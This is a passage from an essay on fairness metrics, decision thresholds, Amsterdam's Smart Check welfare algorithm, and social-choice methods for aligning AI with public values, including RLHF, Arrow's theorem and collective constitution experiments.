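Jeffrey used a standard rule of rational choice, which is to pick the action with the best expected result. Applied to a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, it gives an exact cut-off. Let p be the probability that an application contains a serious error. A false positive is a flag on an application that was fine, and a false negative is a failure to flag one that wasn't. If the system flags the application, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is better when the first of these is smaller, which works out as:

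p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should flag any application whose probability p of being faulty is above 50%. If investigating an honest person is ten times as bad as missing a faulty application, the cut-off is 10/11, or 91%. If missing the faulty application is ten times as bad, it is 1/11, or 9%. The cut-off depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to value the distress of an investigation in money. But somebody has to decide how bad one mistake is compared with the other, because better estimates of p don't determine the ratio.

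Engineers who choose a cut-off because it "worked well in testing" have also chosen a ratio, even if they don't know what it is. Anyone can use the formula to calculate that ratio from the cut-off, provided the system's scores really are probabilities.

### Three ways to count mistakes

A cut-off settles how to trade one kind of mistake against the other. It doesn't settle how the mistakes should fall on different groups of people, and there are several ways to measure that. Three of them cause most of the trouble:

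- Predictive value is the share of flags that are right.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong whom the system flags anyway.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with something wrong whom the system misses.

Each measure seems like one a fair system should equalise between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 applications contain serious errors, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 300 do, a base rate of 30%. The system finds 70% of the faulty applications in each group, and 70% of its flags are correct in each group.

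| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 500 | 300 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Sound applications flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 90 of 700 = 13% |

An honest applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest applicant in group B. Nobody has treated the groups differently on purpose, and the other two measures match exactly across the two groups.

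The designers could bring group A's false positive rate down to 13%, but something else would have to change. If the system still found 350 faulty applications in group A, it could wrongly flag only 64 sound ones, so 84% of its flags there would be right. Flags would then not be equally reliable for the two groups. If the designers instead kept predictive value at 70%, the system could make only 214 flags in group A and would miss 350 of the 500 faulty applications.

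The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It follows from the definitions. Writing b for the base rate, PV for predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PV)/PV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are equal, unless the system produces no false positives or finds nothing.

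#### A theorem about scores

Many systems produce a score between 0 and 1 instead of a flag, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the conflict arises for them too. They set out three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means that of the people in each group who score 0.6, for example, 60% have the property in question. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. The third is the same requirement for people who don't have it. All three can hold together only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

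This follows from a little algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members with the property, and y the average score of its other members. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the property, so bx + (1 − b)y = b, which rearranges to (1 − b)y = b(1 − x). With a base rate of 50%, y must equal 1 − x. With a base rate of 30%, y must equal three-sevenths of 1 − x. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

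Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds. They do not recommend any of the conditions over the others. The result does not depend on the use of a computer, so it applies equally to a panel of human officials who write down probabilities.

Better AI will shrink the gap between the groups' false positive rates, but not the ratio between them. Suppose a new system finds 95% of the faulty applications in each group and 95% of its flags are right. The false positive rates fall to 5% in group A and about 2% in group B, so the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 3. But honest people in group A are still 2.3 times as likely to face an investigation as honest people in group B, because that ratio depends only on the base rates as long as the other two measures match. A ministry looking at the gap and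 an honest applicant in group A looking at the ratio could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the problem was nearly solved or had not changed at all.

#### The COMPAS dispute

The theorem came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk, and among those who did, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low-risk. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest.

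Kleinberg and colleagues point out that critics of COMPAS were saying it failed the two conditions on average scores, while its defenders were saying it was calibrated. Both could be right about the numbers, and no further data about COMPAS could settle which condition a court should care about most. Data could have settled whether rearrest was a good proxy for reoffending, a separate question that arises because police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime.

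### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few governments have worked through these choices as openly as the city of Amsterdam, which spent several years building a system to screen welfare applications. The Dutch had good reason to be careful, because nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud in a scandal that involved a risk-profiling algorithm. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

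The city's system, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to pick out applications for investigators to examine. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the investigations that human caseworkers started found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and wanted a larger share of them to find wrongdoing.

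It gave journalists unusual access to the system. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. For the original version of the model, the results were:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
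| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants on the second, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

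#### Choosing a definition

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's guide for developers, says that there is no universally accepted definition of a fair model. It offers a "fairness tree", developed at the University of Chicago, that leads developers to a measure through a series of questions. These include whether they care about who gets selected or about errors, whether they trust the labels in the data, and whether the system punishes people or helps them. For a system that punishes, the final question is whom they are most concerned about. If the answer is everyone, the tree recommends equalising the share of each whole group that the system wrongly flags. If it is the people who get investigated, the tree recommends equalising the share of flags that are wrong. If it is the people who did nothing to warrant an investigation, the tree recommends equalising false positive rates.

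For Smart Check, the city chose to measure fairness by the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports, it reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, as too narrowly concerned with efficiency.

Data scientists at the City of Amsterdam used the same tree for a model that looks for illegal holiday rentals, but chose a different measure. They also regarded an investigation as a burden that people should face only when necessary, but they were most concerned about residents who had done nothing wrong, so they chose the false positive rate. Both choices are defensible, and they can lead to different systems. If Smart Check wrongly flagged 100 people in each of the two imaginary groups of 1,000, it would satisfy the city's definition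 exactly, but an honest person would have a 20% chance of being investigated in group A and a 14% chance in group B. The tree makes the value judgement easy to see, which is useful, but people still have to make that judgement.

#### Who had a say

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, who all approved. The Participation Council, whose 15 members represent welfare recipients, did not approve when the city consulted it. The city used fewer variables and dropped age in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate.

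The city went ahead despite that objection, which applies whichever measure is equalised. A system could satisfy every measure in the tree and still subject thousands of honest people to a risk score to catch a few dishonest ones.

#### The correction

The first full test, in May 2022, showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city had also checked its human caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

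The team corrected the model by reweighting its training data, about 3,400 past investigations. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. The team reversed this weighting for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application.

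The correction worked by the city's definition, nearly eliminating the gap in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable and removing mistaken ones made them more reliable still. The correction also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

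The theorem rules out equality on every measure at once, but a badly built model can often improve on several measures together, for example by reducing errors for the group it gets wrong most often. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it calls trade-offs between fairness measures mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

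Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that balancing the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing for this quickly gets hard because five yes-or-no characteristics make 32 combinations, so even 1,600 applications would average only 50 people per combination, few of them wrongly flagged.

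#### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers would have, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

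The excess of flags probably came from the cut-off. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If the scores were true probabilities, the formula would imply that a needless investigation was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed one (0.56 ÷ 0.44). But more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. If those figures are roughly the true base rates, and the cases were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 meant a real probability of about 9%. (The odds fall from 1.27 to 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096.) A 9% cut-off makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating an honest person, which the city presumably didn't believe, since it had set out to spare honest people.

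Lighthouse Reports also thinks the cut-off was too low and notes that raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongful flags instead of 80. A difference that large would turn up about one time in six even if the model treated men and women identically.

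Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing for perhaps another year, though he conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The two men disagreed about how much evidence was enough, as Rudner would have expected. If wrongly keeping a discriminatory system is much worse than wrongly scrapping a fair one, an inconclusive result is a good reason to stop.

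The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased.

The public Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check stresses that the algorithm only advised and that employees made every decision. Jeffrey's division of labour is similar, but his adviser would have passed on the probability. According to the entry, the algorithm instead labelled each application either "research-worthy" or "not research-worthy". Choosing a label already involves a judgement about how bad wrongly applying one label is compared with wrongly applying the other.

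### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The conflict between measures matters less if most of them have little to do with fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued for roughly this with an example about coins, given here with different numbers. Two rooms each hold 100 people, and everyone has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In the first room, 50 coins have an 80% chance and 50 have 20%. In the second, 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have 40%. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

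The algorithm seems as fair as it could be, since it uses all the evidence and ignores which room people are in. Yet of the 50 people in each room whose coins will typically land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10 in the first room and 20 in the second, giving false positive rates of 20% and 40%. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal false positive rates, and he argues the same about the other common statistical measures, with the possible exception of calibration within groups.

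This seems right for the coins, but we don't know welfare applicants' true probabilities. Unequal error rates in a real system could come from real differences between the groups, as they do with the coins, from biased records, or from a model that works badly for people who are rare in its training data. They are therefore a good reason to investigate, but not proof of unfairness. Calibration also isn't enough for fairness. A system that scored everyone in group A at 0.5 and everyone in group B at 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, but with a cut-off of 0.4, it would flag all 1,000 people in group A and nobody in group B.

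Hedden's argument also leaves value judgements in the specification. Hedden starts from a case that seems obviously fair and rejects any criterion that counts it as unfair, a method Chisholm called particularism. Someone could think that the people in the second room had a legitimate complaint without contradicting any fact about the coins.

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian explain the conflict differently, arguing that different measures suit different assumptions about society. One assumption is that what you see is what you get, so differences in the data reflect real differences between people. The other is that groups are basically equal, so differences in the data come from unequal treatment or faulty measurement. Someone who makes the first assumption will want a score to mean the same thing for everyone, while someone who makes the second will want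 the system to select equal shares of each group.

In Amsterdam, 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data seemed to deserve investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. The two pictures would explain this gap differently. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes on the forms, or caseworkers may have been quicker to label their applications suspicious. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. The cause of the gap is partly a factual question, which the city could have investigated by having caseworkers re-examine a sample of old files with names and nationalities removed.

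The answer would not always settle what to do. *The Fairness Handbook* gives two assumptions that can support selecting equal shares: that everybody is equal, and that everybody should be equal. The blind test could provide evidence against the first but not the second, because someone can accept that non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes, blame a confusing form in a foreign language, and think it wrong to investigate them more often as a result. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists many more definitions with their assumptions, so designers can at least look up what each definition assumes.

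### When there isn't enough to go round

Systems that hand out help often have less of it than people need, so the cut-off depends on the budget as well as on the two kinds of mistake. If a city has 100 homes, the 101st person on the list gets nothing, however likely she is to need one. The formula can still describe this, since giving a home to the wrong person deprives someone else of it, and that harm grows as homes become scarcer. But a finance committee can move the cut-off by changing the budget, without discussing fairness.

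In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two ways of rationing help. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets help before anyone in the next. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed proportion of the available help. They assume no discrimination within any category, so any gap between groups comes from the rationing rule and from who is in which category.

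One example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024, with families ranked above single adults for permanent housing. Refugees in the shelters are more likely than non-refugees to be in families. If the city can house only 5% of the people in its shelters, strict ranking gives a refugee a 5.5% chance of a home and a non-refugee a 4.4% chance. Giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% cuts the refugees' relative advantage from 26% to 13%. It also gives about 140 of the 468 homes to single adults while families are still waiting, which the people who ranked families first might consider the wrong result.

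The absolute gap under strict ranking is only about one percentage point, and Moon and Guha suggest that a policymaker could be satisfied with it. People competing for housing may instead notice the relative gap, which is 26%. Under strict ranking, the relative gap can grow without limit as resources shrink, because a group with hardly anyone in the top category has almost no chance of help. In the shelter example it stays fairly modest. Someone who has just been turned away may care less about either gap than about the 95% of people in the shelters who got nothing.

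## Learning the criteria from the public

Perhaps designers can avoid choosing values themselves by letting the system learn them from the public, although the criteria would still depend on the public's value judgements. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it formally. The disability tribunal's designers might therefore learn more by showing people pairs of rulings than by asking them to define "reasonably".

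Developers of language models already do something like this through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developers then train the first model to write high-scoring answers. Nobody has to write down a criterion in this process, but someone still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them, how to combine their answers, and what to do about people in the minority.

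### Whom to ask and what to ask

Suppose the ministry wants 1,000 people's views on the tribunal. If 5% of adults claim disability benefits, a representative sample will include about 50 claimants. The ministry could instead reserve half the places for claimants, who have the most to lose, or give extra weight to doctors, who know more about back pain. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from everyone the system will affect, then choosing a representative group or letting people elect or appoint delegates. It notes that developers have mostly gathered feedback from workers hired through online platforms. It leaves open whether every person's answer should count equally, as votes normally do.

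The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of respondents. Nearly everyone will agree that the tribunal should refuse as few entitled people as possible. Far fewer will agree on how many days of delay to accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, which is what the designers need to know. For its first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. It found that 64% feared job losses and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Designers can learn from these results what people hope for and fear, but not how many job losses people would accept in exchange for a cure.

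### Three ways to count the same votes

Suppose the ministry asks a representative sample to rank three criteria. Criterion A avoids wrongful refusals, however long claims take. Criterion C decides claims as fast as possible. Criterion B is a compromise that counts one wrongful refusal as thirty days of delay. (The votes are invented.)

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
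|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | C | B | A |
| 25% | B | C | A |

Under the plurality method, the criterion with the most first choices wins, so the ministry adopts A. Under the Borda count, a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, so B wins with 125 points per 100 people, against 95 for C and 80 for A. If the ministry instead eliminates the criterion with the fewest first choices, B drops out, the votes of the 25% who ranked it first go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

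There is a good argument for B, which would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35 in separate votes. But separate votes don't always produce a winner. In a 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, even though each voter's preferences are consistent. The points count, elimination, and a method that ignores the narrowest of the three majorities each produce a different winner.

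The ministry could also ask the public to choose the counting method. If people judge the methods by the results they expect, the 40% who like A will rank plurality first, the points count second and elimination third. The other two groups will also rank the methods to match their own preferences, so the votes on methods will have the same pattern as the votes on criteria. Each method will then win if it is used to count the votes on methods.

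### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. Take at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, each of whom ranks all the options. Arrow wanted a method of turning these rankings into a single public ranking that met five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The public ranking is complete, so it compares every pair of options, and transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
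- If everyone prefers one option to another, the public ranking does too.
- How the public ranking orders two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference between two options becomes the public's, whatever anyone else prefers.

The theorem is that no method meets all five.

The points count breaks the fourth condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the 35% change their ranking from C, B, A to C, A, B. Nobody has changed how they rank B against C. But B falls from 125 points to 90 while C stays at 95, so C now ranks above B.

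Giving up the first condition is sometimes reasonable. Here the three criteria lie on a line from caution to speed, and nobody ranks the compromise last. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority votes can't form a cycle when everyone's preferences fit such a line. But a tribunal's criteria also differ in cost, accuracy and the clarity of letters, so a ministry can't count on preferences fitting a single line.

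Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a method for combining rankings must relax the fourth condition to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. The result then depends partly on which options are listed. Suppose an official splits criterion C, the speed criterion, into two nearly identical versions, and everyone who ranked C now ranks the first version just above the second. With four options, first place earns three points. The first version of C gets 195 points and B gets 190, so the speed criterion wins because it was listed twice.

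This matters for language models because the usual training method is, in effect, a points count. It adjusts each answer's score until the answer's predicted win rate across its comparisons equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their average win rate. In the example, B wins 60% of comparisons with A and 65% with C, an average of 62.5%, which matches its 125 points out of a possible 200. The method is exactly equivalent to a points count only with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer.

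Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so near-duplicates are common in the training data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody still has to specify how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates. They also report that a reward model can score an answer below another that everyone likes less, which would not happen in any ordinary election. This can happen because the model has to fit all its comparisons with one limited set of parameters.

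Before training, many developers replace the individual votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. This changes the method to one that counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. A 51% majority then has the same effect as unanimity, so the minority's views are lost.

### Counting how much people care

Arrow's method receives only rankings, so it can't take account of how much anyone cares. Amartya Sen's solution was to add comparisons between people's welfare, which he defended in his Nobel lecture, published as *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). The impossibility remains even if we measure how strongly each person feels, unless we can also compare one person's gain with another's loss. With such comparisons, the ministry could rank the options by everyone's total welfare, or by the welfare of whoever would be worst off, and get a consistent ranking without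 a dictator.

The table below has the same rankings for the three groups as before, but adds numbers, also invented, for how well off each group would be under each criterion. The 40% dread losing their benefit, and the others don't much mind which criterion wins.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The 35% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The 25% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average for the public | 5.8 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
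| Worst-off group | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Criterion A now has the highest average and the best result for the worst-off group, but it would lose a majority vote against either of the others.

But the ministry can't observe these numbers directly. If it asked people to score the criteria from 0 to 10, many would give 10 to their favourite and 0 to the one they liked least, even if they barely cared. If everyone stretched their answers this way, the averages would be 4 for A, 4.65 for B and 4.75 for C, so C would win. People's feelings are the same in both calculations, but one could defend the stretching as giving each person an equal say, or reject it for treating a mild preference like a strong one.

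People who know how the scores will be used may also exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. By scoring it 0, the evaluator lowers the average from 5 to 4. Using the median removes this incentive, but it also ignores how far the unhappiest people's scores fall below it, which the scores were meant to measure.

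Ordinary preference training doesn't collect enough information for Sen's solution. According to Halpern and colleagues, a single comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from one split evenly between two passionate camps, because each answer wins half the time in both cases. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how views are distributed. The designers would then have to specify whether to optimise for the average or for something more egalitarian.

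### Asking the public about AI

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to train a language model to follow principles written by the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), believe it was the first such model. The principles formed a constitution, a written list against which a model grades answers during training. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can debate such a list much more easily than the unexplained choices of crowdworkers.

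A sample of 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. This gives minorities some protection, because a statement needs support in both groups to score well. Suppose one group has 90% of the participants and the other has 10%. A statement that 95% of the large group and 70% of the small group agree with scores 0.67, while a statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74, even though the first has more support overall (92.5% compared with 86%).

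The score also depends on the number of groups. With 90% support in each group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.66 if there are four. The cut-off in the experiment was 0.723.

About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on it did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on the company's version, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly further from those of Americans of every ideology, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for an impartial model, which need not share the public's opinions.

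In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its account of the project, Anthropic is unusually frank about what the organisers decided. They excluded people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the process, and cut the public's statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful material and requests they considered infeasible. They set the cut-off for inclusion so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as the company's. Early versions of the models responded to "hey" by apologising for previous harmful answers, so the engineers reduced the weight on harmlessness in training, a setting the public hadn't voted on.

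OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from the company's existing rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible responses to each. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI warns that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training.

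OpenAI staff chose the requests, prepared the responses and required participants to read English. After an internal review, they adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. The staff didn't ask the participants whether the proposed changes matched what the participants had meant. The review left the final decision with the company, but it had a reasonable purpose, since someone ranking individual answers may not think about what happens when a chatbot gives the same political advice to millions of people.

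In *CoVal*, a follow-up published in January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests to find out why people preferred the responses they did. The full set keeps contradictory criteria. For example, for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context. A shorter set keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

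To score answers with the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as an equally well-rated one that only its author saw, whereas with a square root it would count four times as much. In a test on new answers, the scores predicted the crowd's combined choice between two answers about 75% of the time, but an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. Criteria that describe a crowd fairly well can therefore still be a poor guide to what any one person in it wants.

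#### Agents that speak for people

Most people don't have time to help set the criteria for every public system. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. In the study, 746 people took part in dividing an AI safety budget. They preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

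In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had less. Agents also gained influence by asking for specific amounts of money, and an honest request helped more than an exaggerated one. A government that used such agents would have to decide whether everyone gets the same model and who speaks last. The researchers also fixed the four priorities that shared the budget, so nobody could propose a fifth.

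In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that whoever designs a public process makes value-laden choices before the public has authorised anyone to make them. They propose giving a national AI model a constitution that citizens keep revising. In their simulations, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. The result therefore depends heavily on who appoints the committee.

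### Criteria that win on every view

A ministry may not need a complete ranking. If one option ranks first under every reasonable counting method or set of values, designers can adopt it without choosing among them. Sen defended incomplete rankings of this kind. This approach seems to be the best reply to the charge that designers must impose contested values. They would still be acting on a value judgement, but one that hardly anyone disputes.

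Such a ranking can rule options out. In the ministry's pilot, version A was faster and agreed with human members more often, while version B lost fewer appeals. If a third version did worse than both on all three measures, the ministry could drop it without discussing the value of a day's delay. But it still couldn't choose between A and B this way. Adding more measures wouldn't help, because an option that is worse on every measure in a short list may be better on one in a longer list. If the ministry also measured the clarity of letters, and the third version wrote the clearest ones, the ministry could no longer rule it out this way.

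The three counting methods agree on even less. Plurality ranks the criteria A, C, B, the points count ranks them B, C, A, and elimination ranks them C, A, B. No two criteria appear in the same order in all three rankings. If everyone ranked a fourth criterion last, such as deciding claims by tossing a coin, all three methods would rank it last too.

Partial rankings work better when people's values differ only moderately. Among the three national budgets compared earlier, the mixed budget ranked first for any weight on the poor, η, between about 0.56 and 2.4. People who favour 0.8, 1.3 and 2 can therefore all support it without settling their disagreement. But if the range runs from 0, at which every pound counts the same, to values so high that only the poorest group counts, no budget beats any other. The designers would then have to decide which values of η are reasonable. This is a smaller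 decision than picking one value and easier to defend, but leaving out either end of the range would exclude a view that some people hold.

Agreement also gets rarer as the number of value sets grows. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 90% chance of ranking a given pair of options in the usual order. If they vary independently, all ten will agree on only about 35% of pairs (0.9¹⁰). Real value sets overlap, so the true share could be higher, but agreement is probably lowest on the options that people argue about.

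The public experiments fit this pattern. In the 2023 experiment, the median score was 0.70, below the cut-off, so at least half of the 275 statements failed. Some failed because they were unpopular, such as the proposal that AI should be an ordained minister, but Anthropic lists two that failed because the groups disagreed. One was that AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Whether collective welfare or individual liberty comes first is one of the questions an AI governor would most need answered to set a disability budget.

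The shorter list of criteria in *CoVal* has similar gaps. In one request, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The full list included both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The short list includes neither, but requires the model to warn about the legal risks and challenge sexist stereotypes. The model still has to reply in some tone, so its training will determine whether it objects morally or stays neutral.

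Agreement may also depend on how vague the question is. Anthis and colleagues first had agents write general policy statements about groups of AI agents working together, on behalf of simulated people who were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. When the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, so that more money for one priority meant less for another, the outcomes varied more. A ministry that asked only for principles could therefore mistake agreement on vague statements for real consensus.

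Beltoft and colleagues would at least record what remains undecided. Their constitution marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and prints the minority's wording of a contested provision beside the majority's. A model could then describe both views, use the majority's by default, or pass the matter to a human. Describing both views suits a chatbot but not a tribunal, which has to grant or refuse the claim. Passing contested claims to officials would be safer, but they would then decide the cases where their own values matter most.

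If the ministry acts only where every set of values leads to the same choice, it can't replace its human members with version A or version B, because each is worse than the other on something. It will probably keep the existing tribunal and its backlog. That leaves people who value speed worse off, and they never agreed that the existing tribunal should be the default when values conflict.

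## Who has the authority to set the criteria

Being good at choosing criteria doesn't give anyone the right to choose them. Suppose a retired judge who has decided 20,000 disability claims writes a specification for the tribunal's AI judge, and a friend at the software company installs it. Even if every number in it is sensible, claimants could object that nobody asked her to write it. A legislature does have the right to choose the criteria, but most of its members have never read a claim file.

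The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Estlund's target is an argument for rule by experts, which the legal philosopher Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, restates roughly as follows:

1. There are good and bad outcomes of public decisions, whatever procedure produces them, and we ought to judge procedures by those outcomes.
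2. In any society, some people are better than others at telling which outcomes are good.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.

Conclusion: authority should go to the people who know best.

Legitimacy here is what a public body needs to coerce people rightfully. Estlund can grant that experts exist and still deny that they should rule, because he thinks a procedure is legitimate only if people can understand its justification and could not reasonably reject it. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, so they could reject a government run by any particular group of them.

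One reply is that "reasonably" needs its own criterion. No procedure, including majority voting, passes the test if every objection counts, so somebody has to decide which objections are sensible. Democracies also already let experts decide many things, such as interest rates. But a parliament appoints those experts, or sets up the body that does, and it can change the law if it dislikes the results. So Estlund's argument seems to me too weak to stop experts from setting the criteria, but strong enough to require that somebody with authority give them that task.

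### Danaher's threat of algocracy

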